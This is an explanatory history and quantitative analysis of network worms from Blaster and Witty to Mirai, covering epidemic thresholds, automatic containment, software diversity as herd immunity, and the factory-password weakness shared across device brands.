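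The 8 million systems that used the tool are probably the better guide, although some may have been infected long after August. In the Microsoft paper *Win32/Blaster*, Braverman claims that Blaster reached more computers than any earlier malicious software. That is hard to reconcile with the 50 million infections that Halstead and Righetti list for ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000.

### Still finding new hosts a year later

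In August and September 2004, the same monitor recorded Blaster from more than 200,000 addresses. Providers change their customers' addresses, so counting blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses is more reliable. The worm was active in about 90,000 such blocks, and about 73 percent of them had shown no sign of Blaster during the original outbreak.

Blaster was still moving to new hosts as owners cleaned or replaced old ones. PCs set up from old Windows discs lacked the patch that made others immune. Measles persists in a similar way, because births keep adding children who have no immunity. Microsoft's removal tool, released in January 2004, hardly changed the monitor's counts, despite millions of downloads. Two years after the outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

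### Witty and the safety of rare software

Owners had 26 days to patch against Blaster but only one to patch against Witty. Witty infected only computers running firewalls or intrusion detectors from Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected network traffic for attacks, and the worm exploited a buffer overflow in their code for reading messages from ICQ, a chat service. ISS announced the flaw and released corrected versions on 18 March 2004, and the worm appeared the next evening.

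*The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that the number of active hosts levelled off after 45 minutes, and estimates that Witty infected at most 12,000 hosts. *Witty once more* (Mikko, 2004), a post on F-Secure's blog, argues that this estimate is too low, because some hosts crashed almost at once and others were behind firewalls that hid their traffic.

Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, reconstructed the Witty worm's random number generator and showed that it always skipped 10 percent of Internet addresses. About a tenth of vulnerable hosts therefore escaped infection by luck.

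Shannon and Moore conclude that a remotely exploitable bug in "any minimally popular piece of software" is enough for a successful worm. Slammer's scan rate had already suggested this, and Witty confirmed it. At Witty's peak, the average infected host sent about 970 packets a second. With 12,000 vulnerable hosts, that gives an initial compromise rate, K, of nearly 10 hosts per hour and a doubling time of just over four minutes. At Code Red's six scans a second, a worm starting on one host would have taken six and a half days to infect half of the same population.

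Rarity still limited the number of victims, and it would have protected hosts better if Witty had been more destructive. After each batch of 20,000 packets, the worm picked one of eight possible disk numbers and, if the host had that disk, overwrote a random part of it. With 12,000 vulnerable hosts, a copy needed about 18 batches to infect another host, which meant about two overwrites on a machine with one disk. With 1,000 vulnerable hosts, it would have needed about 215 batches and 27 overwrites, and many machines might have crashed first. In the actual outbreak, half of Witty's hosts had stopped sending packets within 12 hours.

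### Did the attacker have a list of targets?

Witty infected 110 hosts in its first ten seconds, far too many for one host scanning at random. Shannon and Moore suggest that the attacker either had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some. Kumar and colleagues traced most of these early victims to a single US military installation and argue that the attacker used a list.

Errata Security (2014) has a different explanation. Some ISS products watched all the traffic on a network link, so a packet sent to any of thousands or millions of addresses could infect a single sensor. The Army base monitored networks elsewhere with sensors that used the base's own addresses.

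The attacker's launch program sent 647 bytes, but Witty's own packets were at least 768 bytes long. Each host that the attacker infected directly filled the next 121 bytes with whatever was in its memory, and hosts infected later copied those bytes. If the attacker had started with a list of 100 targets, there should have been about 100 different versions of these bytes, but Errata Security found two.

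Kumar and colleagues had rejected sensors as an explanation because many of the early victims had received no worm packets in their own block of 65,536 addresses. But that evidence does not rule out sensors that were watching other blocks. Given this and the two findings, sensors are the more convincing explanation.

If so, Witty was a poor fit for the random-mixing model. A sensor monitoring 65,536 addresses is 65,536 times as likely to receive a random packet as a PC with one address. In the logistic model, starting with 110 infected hosts instead of one cuts the time to infect half the population from 58 minutes to 29. A worm with no list of targets would have lacked this head start if it had attacked equally rare software that read only traffic sent to its own host.

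### How fast would automatic containment have to be?

Patching and manually installed filters were both too slow to stop Witty. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues had used simulations to work out what automatic filters would need to achieve. Their simulated worm probed random addresses, as Code Red did, but at ten per second instead of about six. They measured how far it spread among 360,000 vulnerable hosts in 24 hours.

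One method, blacklisting, blocks all traffic from hosts identified as infected. It kept infections below 1 percent only if the system blocked each host within 20 minutes of its infection. This limit follows from the epidemic threshold, R0 = 1. A host can spread the worm only until the system blocks it, so R0 is K multiplied by the reaction time. Here K is about 3 per hour, so R0 reaches 1 at 20 minutes. By the same calculation, the limit for Witty would have been about six minutes, or 12 seconds if 360,000 hosts had run the ISS products.

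The other method, content filtering, blocks any packet that matches the worm's code. Detecting the worm once is enough to block every copy, so the system had two hours to react. For a worm ten times as fast, blacklisting had to start within three minutes to keep infections to 10 percent, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 scans a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

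The preceding figures assume filters everywhere. With a two-hour reaction time, filters around three-quarters of customer networks still let the slower worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts. Filters at the 40 largest Internet providers kept that share below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through those providers. But for a worm making 100 scans a second, even filters at the 100 largest could not keep the share below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted.

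A worm can keep growing through a small gap in filtering. At 100 scans a second, its growth rate K is about 30 per hour. Filters that block 99 percent of attempts reduce K to 0.3 per hour, which still allows roughly 1,400-fold growth in a day if nobody removes the worm.

### Seventeen major worms

Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, using a dataset compiled by Tom Johansmeyer:

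| Years | Worms | Individuals, known or suspected | Organised groups | States | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2007–2008 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The list is a weak basis for counting worms. It includes only those publicly claimed to have caused more than $800 million in damage, and Halstead and Righetti doubt many of those claims. It omits Witty and even Blaster, which had millions of victims. Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real, because they found no reason why the claims would have become more or less inflated over time.

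Nine of the 13 worms up to 2004 spread mainly by email, so flaws in network services have little to do with much of the decline. Halstead and Righetti attribute that part of the decline to better mail filters. Worms that needed no action from users also became rarer. The list has four from 2001 to 2004, or six with Blaster and Witty. From 2005 to 2016 it has only Conficker.

### Why they became rare

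Three days after Blaster appeared, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported that Microsoft would change the firewall settings on new copies of XP. Service Pack 2, a large free update released in 2004, turned on an improved firewall by default. A firewall that rejects unrequested connections removes a host from N even if the host has the flaw and no patch exists.

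Sasser, which spread through another Windows service in April 2004, was the last major network worm for some time. A year later, Microsoft's *Sasser Worm Anniversary MSRC Learnings* (2005) reported no successor. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* reports that only 3 percent of the infections Microsoft's removal tool cleaned in March 2006 were on PCs with Service Pack 2. The article does not compare this figure with the share of PCs that had the update, but it judges that the default firewall would have stopped nearly all such attacks.

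Microsoft also made automatic updates the normal choice on XP. According to Halstead and Righetti, this raised the share of users with current patches from 5 to 90 percent. For a flaw Microsoft has already patched, that reduces the vulnerable share from 95 to 10 percent and cuts both N and a random scanner's K by a factor of more than nine.

Home routers probably contributed to the decline too. Most use address translation, which lets several PCs share one public address. These routers normally drop unexpected incoming connections because they have no record of which PC should receive them. Memory protections also made exploits harder to write. Some stop the processor from running data as instructions, and others move programs to unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address usually fails. The effects of these changes are difficult to separate because many arrived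 within a few years of one another.

Attackers' aims were also changing. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from an attacker, who can rent them out or use them to send spam. The attacker wants to keep control of these computers, but a worm that floods the Internet prompts people to clean them up. Shannon and Moore considered botnets the greater threat because they are stealthier and attackers can change what they do. Attackers also used the flaw that Blaster exploited to build botnets, installing a program called SDBot that they could control through chat channels.

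CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports that 62 percent of the 5.7 million PCs cleaned by Microsoft's tool contained a program that gave an attacker remote control. This shows how common covert remote control had become by 2006, but not how many of those attackers would otherwise have released worms. Halstead and Righetti note that Conficker's owners never used their botnet for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention.

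### Updates that depend on uniformity

Microsoft could protect so many PCs at once because they all ran Windows. Moore and colleagues had written in 2003 that automatic updates from a central authority would require a level of trust and coordination that did not yet exist. A shared operating system and a single supplier provided much of that trust and coordination. By contrast, owners of products containing the database engine that Slammer attacked had depended on many suppliers.

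Widespread patching complicates the case for diversity because it can do about as much as a tenfold increase in the number of operating systems. If a million PCs run one operating system and 90 percent have the patch for a flaw, a worm can infect 100,000. If the same PCs were divided equally among ten systems and only 5 percent of owners installed patches, a flaw in one system would leave 95,000 vulnerable.

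The comparison changes if the worm arrives before the patch. All million PCs in the uniform population are then vulnerable, but only 100,000 in the varied one are, so a worm that scans random addresses spreads ten times as fast in the uniform population. Automatic updates would have helped little against Witty unless they had reached owners within a day.

Blaster contained code to flood windowsupdate.com, an address for the service that distributed the patch against the worm. An attacker who took control of a shared update service, instead of blocking it, could send malicious software to every PC that trusted it, including fully patched ones.

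## Software diversity as herd immunity, 2003 to 2015

When enough people are immune to a disease, even the unvaccinated are protected, because an infected person rarely meets anyone who can catch it and the outbreak dies out. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity. Computers that run different software could protect one another in a similar way, because most of a worm's attempts would reach hosts it cannot infect. Between 2003 and 2015, researchers studied how many software variants this would take and where on a network to put them. Stopping a worm like Code Red might have taken hundreds of variants, though ten would have slowed it greatly.

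### How many variants stop an outbreak?

Suppose that in a fully uniform population one infected host would infect R others before its owner cleaned it. Now let only a share q of hosts run the variant that the worm can exploit, and scatter the variants at random. Of the attempts that would have succeeded before, only a share q still do. Each infected host therefore infects Rq others on average, and the outbreak dies out when

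Rq < 1

So more than 1 − 1/R of hosts must run a different variant, the same share of people that a vaccination campaign must immunise. If m variants are equally common, q is 1/m and the condition becomes m > R.

An attacker can choose which variant to attack, so the condition has to hold for the most common one. Having ten variants helps little if one of them runs on 60 percent of hosts. With R at 4, a worm for that variant still has an Rq of 2.4.

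The next table assumes that the variants are equally common, K is 2 per hour in the uniform network, and staff permanently fix half of the infected hosts every hour, so R is again 4. The last column gives the result if the outbreak spreads beyond its first few hosts.

| Variants | Rq | Doubling time at the start | Hosts with the flaw | Hosts infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 28 minutes | 100% | 98% |
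| 2 | 2 | 83 minutes | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.2 hours | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.8 | none, it shrinks | 20% | almost none |

Diversity can push the worm below the epidemic threshold, as it does here with five variants. Above the threshold, it still slows growth, because K falls to Kq. It also limits the fraction of hosts infected to q, since the worm cannot infect hosts without the flaw.

If an attacker tries an exploit on every host from a single machine, software diversity only limits the share of hosts compromised. With five equally common variants, the attacker still compromises 20 percent of hosts, although a worm using the same exploit would die out.

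The threshold also depends on how an attacker combines exploits. A worm that carries exploits for two of the five variants has a q of 0.4 and an Rq of 1.6, so it can cause an epidemic. Five separate worms, each with an exploit for a different variant, would all die out, because each could spread only among hosts of one variant.

### Code Red and 500 variants

Staniford and colleagues put Code Red's K at 1.8 per hour on 19 July 2001 and about 0.7 on 1 August, which they count as 11 days later. If the vulnerable population shrank at a constant rate, and owners cleaned infected hosts at that same rate, then

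γ = ln(1.8/0.7) / (11 × 24) ≈ 0.0036 per hour

An average infected host would have kept spreading the worm for about 280 hours, or nearly 12 days, and R would have been 1.8/0.0036, or about 500. Diversity alone could have prevented the epidemic only if the 359,000 hosts had run more than 500 equally common variants, each on fewer than about 720 hosts.

The weakest assumption is the cleaning rate. K fell because people fixed vulnerable machines, whether or not they were infected, so the fall is weak evidence of how long an infected host stayed infected. The calculation also assumes random mixing, a separate exploit for each variant, and a worm that never stops by itself. The interval is uncertain too, since 19 July to 1 August is closer to 13 days, which would raise R to almost 600.

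Some hosts dropped out much sooner. CAIDA attributes part of the gap between its data and the simple model to hosts that people repaired or isolated during the first day. By midnight, roughly seven hours after the halfway point of the outbreak, more than 150,000 infected hosts had stopped trying to infect others. If all infected hosts had kept dropping out at that rate, R would have been only about 24.

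But neglected machines greatly raise the average. Suppose 150,000 hosts spread the worm for seven hours each and the other 209,000 for the full 280 hours. The average is then 166 hours and R is still about 300, so quick action by two-fifths of owners does not help much if the rest do nothing.

The number of variants needed falls in proportion to the average time before removal:

| Average time before removal | R with K = 1.8 per hour | Equal variants needed |
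|---|---|---|
| 12 days | about 500 | more than 500 |
| 1 day | 43 | 44 |
| 8 hours | 14 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 2 |

No diversity is necessary if a worm can be removed in less than 33 minutes, but few organisations could have done so that quickly. In March 2007 the worm Viking.gt spread across about 1,000 servers and 11,000 office PCs at a Norwegian bank, whose anti-virus software failed to stop it. About 200 people worked in two shifts to remove it by hand. The work took days, because the vendor's first update was flawed and cleaned machines were reinfected.

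Ten variants would have left Code Red far above the threshold, but they would have cut K to 0.18 per hour and lengthened the doubling time to almost four hours. A worm that started on one host at 10:00 UTC would have reached only about a dozen hosts by its programmed stop at midnight. Possibly none of them would have had a wrong clock, which the worm needed to restart in August.

Slammer spread too fast for software diversity to help much. Ten variants would have lengthened its doubling time from 8.5 seconds to 85 seconds, but it would still have infected half of the hosts running the vulnerable variant in under 20 minutes.

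### Worms that can only follow certain links

The condition m > R assumes random mixing, but a worm that spreads through address books or shared folders can reach only the hosts linked to its current host. *Epidemic Spreading in Real Networks* (2003) proposes a threshold for any such network, based on the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix (the spectral radius), which earlier helped explain why hubs did not matter to Code Red.

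The adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every host. It has a 1 where two hosts share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The threshold comes from following a small outbreak:

1. Make a list of each host's probability of being infected.
2. Multiply the list by the matrix. This replaces each host's entry with the sum of its neighbours' entries.
3. Multiply by β, the infection rate along one link. The result is the rate at which each host catches the worm.

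Repeating the matrix multiplication soon stretches the whole list by almost the same factor each time. That factor is the largest eigenvalue, ρ (the Greek letter rho). The outbreak therefore grows at the rate βρ, while owners remove infections at the rate γ, and it dies out if

βρ/γ < 1

βρ/γ replaces R. If every host has k links, ρ is k and the condition is the same as in the Kephart and White model.

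In a star network, where one hub is linked to d other hosts, an infection can travel out from the hub and back by d different routes. Each route takes two steps, so ρ, the growth factor per step, is √d. If the hub has 10,000 neighbours, ρ is 100, even though the average host has only about two links.

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, tested the condition on six networks, including these five:

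| Network | Hosts or addresses | Average links | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Star | 10,001 | 2 | 100 |
| Networks that make up the Internet | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75 |
| Email at a research institution | 1,049 | 71 | 83 |
| Email addresses in the Enron archive | 33,696 | 21 | 118 |

The average number of links can badly understate a virus's ability to spread. If a virus makes 0.02 infections per link before removal, multiplying by the average for the Enron network gives 0.43, below the epidemic threshold of 1. Multiplying by the network's eigenvalue instead gives 2.4, well above the threshold.

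Chakrabarti and colleagues started each simulation with every host infected, ran it for 10,000 steps and repeated it 100 times. On all six networks, the infection died out below the predicted threshold and survived above it. For the star network, the earlier formula based on the mean squared number of links would have put the threshold 50 times too low. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2012) later extended the eigenvalue result to more than 25 models of spread.

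Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley prove in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005) that an outbreak below the threshold dies out quickly. They also show that an outbreak on a large star network can die out quickly even somewhat above the threshold, so exceeding it does not guarantee a long outbreak.

Hubs also make diversity less effective. If every host has a link to every other, m random variants reduce ρ by a factor of about m. In a star whose hub has d neighbours, d/m of them share the hub's variant, so ρ falls only from √d to √(d/m), and a tenfold reduction takes 100 variants. Immunising the hub reduces ρ to zero. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) treats protecting or separating the best-connected hosts as crucial for containment.

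The threshold also does not measure the cap on an outbreak's size. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of two groups of tightly linked hosts joined by a single host. Immunising that host lowers the eigenvalue only from 6.80 to 6.77, but it prevents an outbreak in one group from reaching the other.

### Variants as colours on a map

If neighbouring hosts run different software variants, like neighbouring countries in different colours on a map, a worm with one exploit cannot use the link between them. On a square grid where each host is linked to its four nearest neighbours, two variants in a chessboard pattern stop the worm from using any link. Placing the two variants at random leaves about half of the links usable.

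*On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2004) compares several algorithms for assigning software variants to hosts without a central planner. The goal was to limit how far an attacker could get from one compromised host with a single attack. O'Donnell and Sethu tested the algorithms on a network taken from their university's email logs. The algorithms that combined several strategies tolerated attacks best, and the paper concludes that the method of assigning variants needs diversity too.

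Hosts can choose their software variants locally by following a simple rule. They take turns, and each one switches to whichever of the m variants is least common among its neighbours, if that reduces the number of neighbours with the same variant. Every switch reduces the total number of links a worm can use, which are those between hosts with the same variant, so the switching must eventually stop. No host then shares a variant with more than 1/m of its neighbours. Random assignment achieves this only on average, and some hosts do much worse.

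O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) then measured the epidemic threshold directly on a map of Internet routing and on an artificial random network. Assigning software variants at random raised the threshold, and assigning them by algorithm raised it further.

Colouring is seriously limited because it requires a network that stays much the same, and because the worm's author chooses which network the worm spreads through. An assignment that gives different variants to people who email each other may give the same variant to everybody who uses the same file server. If a worm scans at random, every host is a neighbour of every other, so a perfect colouring would need as many variants as hosts.

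Variants can also share flaws. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* drops the assumption that different products never do, and searches for the assignment that best protects a network when some of them overlap. The simple model shows how much this matters. If an exploit for one variant also works on a share s of all other hosts, q becomes

1/m + (1 − 1/m)s

When R is 10 and there are 20 variants, Rq is 0.5 if s is zero, but 1.45 if s is 10 percent. As the number of variants, m, grows, q approaches s, so if s is more than 1/R, no number of variants can bring Rq below the epidemic threshold of 1.

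Different operating systems may share fairly few security flaws. In a comparison of about 15 years of published flaws in 11 systems, more than half of the 55 pairs had at most one remotely exploitable flaw in common. One shared flaw may be enough for a worm to spread between two systems, though, and hosts running different systems may also share applications and passwords.

### Hole's simulated outbreaks

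*Diversity Reduces the Impact of Malware* (Hole, 2015) proposes using software diversity to halt outbreaks on networks that are now too uniform. In its simulations, an infected host always infects every neighbour running the same software variant and stays infected, so a single infection would take over a connected network that ran only one variant.

One set of simulations had 5,000 wireless devices that could infect only nearby devices, with ten initial infections for each software variant. When devices had five links on average, using three variants kept the total infected to 3.4 percent. With eight links, using five variants kept it to 4.8 percent. In both cases, there were about five or six infected devices for each initial infection, including the initially infected device.

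Hole's formula for the minimum number of software variants divides the mean of the squared number of links per address by the mean number of links, then halves the result. For a network of 1,133 email addresses with an average of 9.6 links, it gives ten variants. With one initial infection per variant, malware reached 8 percent of addresses with ten variants and 4 percent with 16.

The formula probably underestimates the minimum number of variants. On a random network, a host that has just caught a worm through one link has, on average, as many other links as the mean of the squared number of links per host divided by the mean number of links, minus one. This average equals R when every infection attempt succeeds, and it is about 18 for the email network. The simulations fit this figure better than a threshold of ten variants, since each initial infection still reached about nine addresses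 with ten variants and about three with 16.

Immunising hubs reduced infection much more than adding software variants did in a simulation of 10,670 hosts, one of which had 2,312 links. The simulated hosts removed malware and reinstalled their software from time to time. With 14 variants, about 11 percent of hosts were infected at any moment. When 2 percent of hosts were immune, including 33 of the 36 biggest hubs, about 0.1 percent were infected. To find the hubs, the model picked hosts at random and immunised one neighbour of each. This works without a map of the network because a host with many links is a neighbour of many others.

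The calling records of 6.2 million mobile phone subscribers offer some evidence from a real network. Phones whose operating system had a small market share formed only small, separate clusters, so malware that spread from phone to phone along calling links could not have gone far. As an operating system gains market share, its clusters join up.

### Letting the computer make the variants

Writing hundreds of different web servers by hand to stop one worm is impractical, so the variation has to be automated. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley had made an early case for this in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, because diversity makes living systems robust and computers have very little of it. Jackson (2017) reviews several methods. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, can produce a different version each time, for example by inserting instructions that do nothing. A computer can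 also load a program at an unpredictable place in memory, or use its own secret encoding for instructions so that an attacker's code does not run as intended.

Under the simple formula, a random memory layout is very effective. If a program can start at any of 65,536 addresses and the attacker has to guess the right one, K falls by a factor of 65,536. Even a worm with an R of 500 in the uniform population would then be far below the threshold.

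That assumes one guess per host. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, but many server programs restart automatically, and some keep the same layout when they do. At 100 guesses a second, a worm would find the right address after five and a half minutes on average. A Code Red host took 33 minutes to find each vulnerable server, so even if it had stopped scanning while it guessed, K would have fallen only from 1.8 to about 1.5. More possible addresses would make guessing much harder, but a new random layout after each crash would only double the average number of guesses.

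An attacker can also avoid guessing if a flaw reveals the contents of memory, because one leaked address may be enough to work out where everything else is. Many attacks do not depend on the memory layout at all. The Morris worm's mail attack used a debugging option that ran commands as designed, so it would have worked on every version compiled from the same source code. In that case, the share s of hosts with the flaw is 100 percent.

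Compiler-made variants have another advantage if each user downloads a different one. An attacker normally looks for a flaw by studying a copy of the program or comparing it with a patched copy. If the variants fall into L equally common classes that share no exploitable flaw, what the attacker learns from one copy applies to only one user in L. It remains unclear how many such classes a compiler can produce, because two variants may differ in thousands of places and still be vulnerable to the same exploit.

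*Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) proposes that hosts respond to a new vulnerability by introducing more mutations throughout their software, much as the immune system mutates its antibodies. The paper argues that more varied hosts could still cooperate as long as they agree on communication protocols. They would still share any flaw in those protocols.

### The cost of running several systems

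*Mitigating Malicious Packets Attack via Vulnerability-aware Heterogeneous Network Devices Assignment* lists reasons operators keep their equipment alike: simpler maintenance, shared staff training, less complexity and equipment that works together. Compiler-made variants of a program avoid most of the drawbacks of mixed equipment because they look the same to users, though each variant may need its own patch.

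Running more systems also gives an attacker more flaws to choose from. If each system has a 10 percent chance of an exploitable flaw in a given year, a company running ten independent systems, each on a tenth of its computers, has a 65 percent chance of at least one flaw, compared with 10 percent for a company running a single system. The expected number of exposed computers is the same, but the company with ten systems is far less likely to lose them all at once. Diversity therefore suits a company that can survive losing a tenth of its computers, but not one whose secrets could be stolen through a single compromised computer.

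Maintaining many variants may also slow the removal of infected hosts, which weakens diversity's effect on the threshold. With m variants, Rq is K/(mγ). Suppose a company with four variants cleans half of its infected hosts an hour (γ = 0.5), and moving to eight variants halves that rate because staff know each system less well. The product mγ is 2 in both cases, so the company is no closer to stopping an outbreak, although the worm infects new hosts half as fast and can reach only half as many. This example quantifies Spafford's 1988 objection, which applies most strongly to diversity that people have to maintain by hand.

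## Mirai and factory passwords shared across brands, 2016

In 2016 Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of security cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with their factory passwords. Its first version did not exploit any programming error. The devices carried many brand names, but some of those brands sold the same circuit boards and software, so the same login worked on their devices.

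Mirai's creators wanted a botnet that could knock websites and game servers offline by flooding them with traffic. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, they ran a company that both launched such floods and sold Minecraft server operators protection from them.

### A list of 62 logins

In the main study of the outbreak, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues recorded traffic to 4.7 million unused Internet addresses for seven months from July 2016. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a field that normally holds a random number always held the target's address. The monitors received 116 billion such packets, when about 86 would be expected by chance.

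The packets came from 55 million addresses, but devices whose addresses changed were counted more than once, as with Code Red. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. They also collected 1,028 samples of the program, some from decoy devices, and obtained attack records from several victims. To identify the infected devices, they used responses that an Internet-wide scanning service had received from the same addresses.

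Most of the identifiable devices were cameras, recorders and routers, and the most common makers included Dahua, Huawei and ZTE. The proportions are uncertain because fewer than a third of the responses revealed the device's type or maker, and the mix depended on the kind of connection. Cameras and recorders made up 37 percent of the responses over encrypted web connections, while routers made up half of those from file-transfer services.

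Mirai's published code contained 62 username and password pairs, though KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security journalist's website that Mirai had attacked, counted 68. Some passwords, such as "password", could belong to almost any device, while others were specific to one maker's cameras or routers.

These devices used several kinds of processor, which would have stopped a worm compiled for only one. Mirai had versions for many of them, so the login mattered more than the hardware in deciding which devices it could infect.

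Adding even one login could greatly increase the number of devices a botnet infected. *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) describes Masuta, a later variant of Mirai, whose operators added the factory login of an old video recorder. Masuta took over 2,645 devices in Vietnam in a single day, growing from 810 devices to 3,455.

### One supplier and more than 100 brands

Flashpoint's *Mirai Botnet* traced one username and password pair on Mirai's list to Xiongmai, a company in Hangzhou, China. Xiongmai sold boards with software already installed, and other companies built them into recorders and cameras sold under their own names. Antonakakis and colleagues could link the same password only to an "H.264 Chinese DVR", which gives a video format and a product type but no maker.

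Owners had no practical way to change this login because Xiongmai had fixed it in the firmware, the software built into the device. The web page for managing the device did not show the account, and setting a strong password there still left the factory login open through telnet, an old service for controlling a computer remotely. The firmware started telnet automatically, which was also hard to change.

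Flashpoint counted more than 515,000 vulnerable devices on 6 October 2016. That is probably an upper limit on the number Mirai could infect with this login, because Flashpoint identified the devices by their web server software, and Mirai also needed to reach telnet.

Flashpoint found that a very large share of the attacking addresses belonged to Xiongmai-based products, although press reports mostly blamed Dahua. Dahua devices were easier to recognise because they had a distinctive login page. Mirai also shut down the ordinary web service on devices it infected, which may have hidden many Xiongmai products from Antonakakis and colleagues. Their ranking of makers is therefore a poor guide to how much Xiongmai contributed.

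Two years later, SEC Consult's *Millions Of Xiongmai Video Surveillance Devices Can Be Hacked Via Cloud Feature* listed more than 100 brands that sold Xiongmai equipment. Xiongmai's name did not appear on the box, in the manual or on the normal screens. The first half of a hardware address normally identifies the maker, but Xiongmai used ranges registered to other companies, including Cisco-Linksys. A company that listed its cameras by brand or hardware address would have missed that they had the same maker, much as owners had missed the database engine that Slammer attacked.

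SEC Consult estimated from a small sample that at least 9 million Xiongmai devices were online in March 2018. By then the company had fixed, in its new products, the flaws that Mirai used, but the administrator's password was still blank by default and there was a second, undocumented account. Xiongmai's cloud service also made devices reachable through the firewalls that had protected them from Mirai.

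Zhuhai Raysharp was another such supplier besides Xiongmai. Six months before Mirai appeared, CERT/CC's *Zhuhai Raysharp firmware for DVRs from multiple vendors contains hard-coded credentials* (2016) warned that recorders from several brands, all running firmware derived from Raysharp's, had a fixed administrator password.

### Infected devices searched and a server infected

A device infected with Mirai probed random addresses and, when another device answered on telnet, tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from the list. If one worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a report server. A separate program called the loader, rather than the infected device, then logged in, checked the type of system and installed the matching version of Mirai. The new victim started scanning too.

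Mirai was contagious, since every infected device helped to compromise others, but it depended on a central service, the loader. Shutting down the loader would have stopped new infections at once, no matter how many devices were still scanning.

The loader alone seems to have caused the infections in the first few minutes of the outbreak. On 1 August 2016, a single server scanned the Internet for about two hours. Mirai appeared forty minutes later. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning, and within ten minutes, 11,000 were infected. The botnet's early doubling time was 75 minutes, and at that rate growing from one infected device to 11,000 would have taken almost 17 hours. The loader was probably working through logins that the first server had collected.

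Scanning by infected devices better explains the growth that followed. A doubling time of 75 minutes means that K, the infection rate, was about 0.55 per hour, less than a third of Code Red's. The botnet reached 64,500 devices within 20 hours. Growing from 11,000 to that size would have taken only two and a half doublings, or about three hours at the early rate, so the spread must have slowed well before the 20 hours ended.

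Antonakakis and colleagues suggest three reasons why Mirai grew more slowly than earlier worms: weak devices, hit-and-miss password guessing, and a bottleneck at the loader. Guessing may have mattered most. If a device accepts one of the 62 pairs, ten random guesses find it only about one time in six, which cuts K to a sixth. With 300,000 vulnerable devices, roughly the botnet's later size, each infected device would have needed to send about 12 probes a second to produce the observed K. The researchers estimate that most sent fewer than about six, but they consider this estimate too low because it ignores pauses for login attempts. The two rates are close enough that the slow growth could be explained without a loader bottleneck.

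In September the botnet levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. Like Code Red and Slammer, Mirai existed only in memory, so restarting a device removed it, but the device could then be infected again.

By early 2018, central servers seem to have been responsible for more of the spread. Griffioen ran 7,500 decoys for six weeks and saw 39 variants competing for about 200,000 devices. He calculated a reproduction number of 1.0033 and concluded that the variants would die out without servers that kept reinfecting devices. The number is weak evidence for this, because in any steady state each infected device infects about one other before it drops out. The result would be close to 1 even if each infected device would infect five others in a fully susceptible population.

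Reinfection times are better evidence. After a restart, devices took an average of 33 hours to become infected again, but only 1.5 hours when the same variant returned. Random scanning would not give a variant such an advantage on devices it had previously infected. Griffioen suspects, but could not prove, that operators noticed when a device dropped out and had the loader reinfect it using the saved login. Nearly nine in ten new infections were on devices that had been infected before.

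Most variants kept their loaders at the same addresses throughout the study, which made the loaders easy to block. Two variants had changed the design so that infected devices also installed the program on new victims, as an ordinary worm does.

### Dyn and Deutsche Telekom

On 21 October 2016 a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company whose servers translated website names into Internet addresses. Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many other sites became hard to reach. As with Slammer's traffic at MIT, running different software would not have protected against the attack.

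Channel Futures' *Dyn* reported that the attack on Dyn involved tens of millions of addresses. Dyn later reduced its estimate to at most 100,000 malicious devices, according to NHBR's *Dyn issues analysis of 'complex and sophisticated' cyberattacks*. Ordinary computers had kept resending unanswered requests, which made the botnet look much larger. Antonakakis and colleagues found that 71 percent of the attacking addresses in Dyn's records had also been scanning for Mirai. The share was 96 percent for the September attack on KrebsOnSecurity, so other machines may have joined the attack on Dyn. The attacker also targeted PlayStation and Xbox services and was probably more interested in games than in Dyn.

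From 26 November, the next major variant exploited a flaw in the service that Internet providers use to manage home routers remotely, rather than relying on passwords. Factory passwords alone had never brought the total number of infected devices much above 300,000, but it now rose briefly to 600,000, the figure usually given for Mirai's peak.

More than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connections. This is more than the number of devices infected worldwide at the peak, so many of these customers' routers were probably not infected. Failed attacks may have crashed them.

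Deutsche Telekom could patch its routers automatically, and infections fell soon afterwards, though some routers may have needed a restart first. Most cameras and recorders had no comparable update system. By late February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Infections at Telefónica Colombia, once the provider with the most, had fallen by 98.5 percent. A drop that steep suggests the provider took action, since thousands of owners are unlikely to have secured their devices separately.

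### Descendants of the published code

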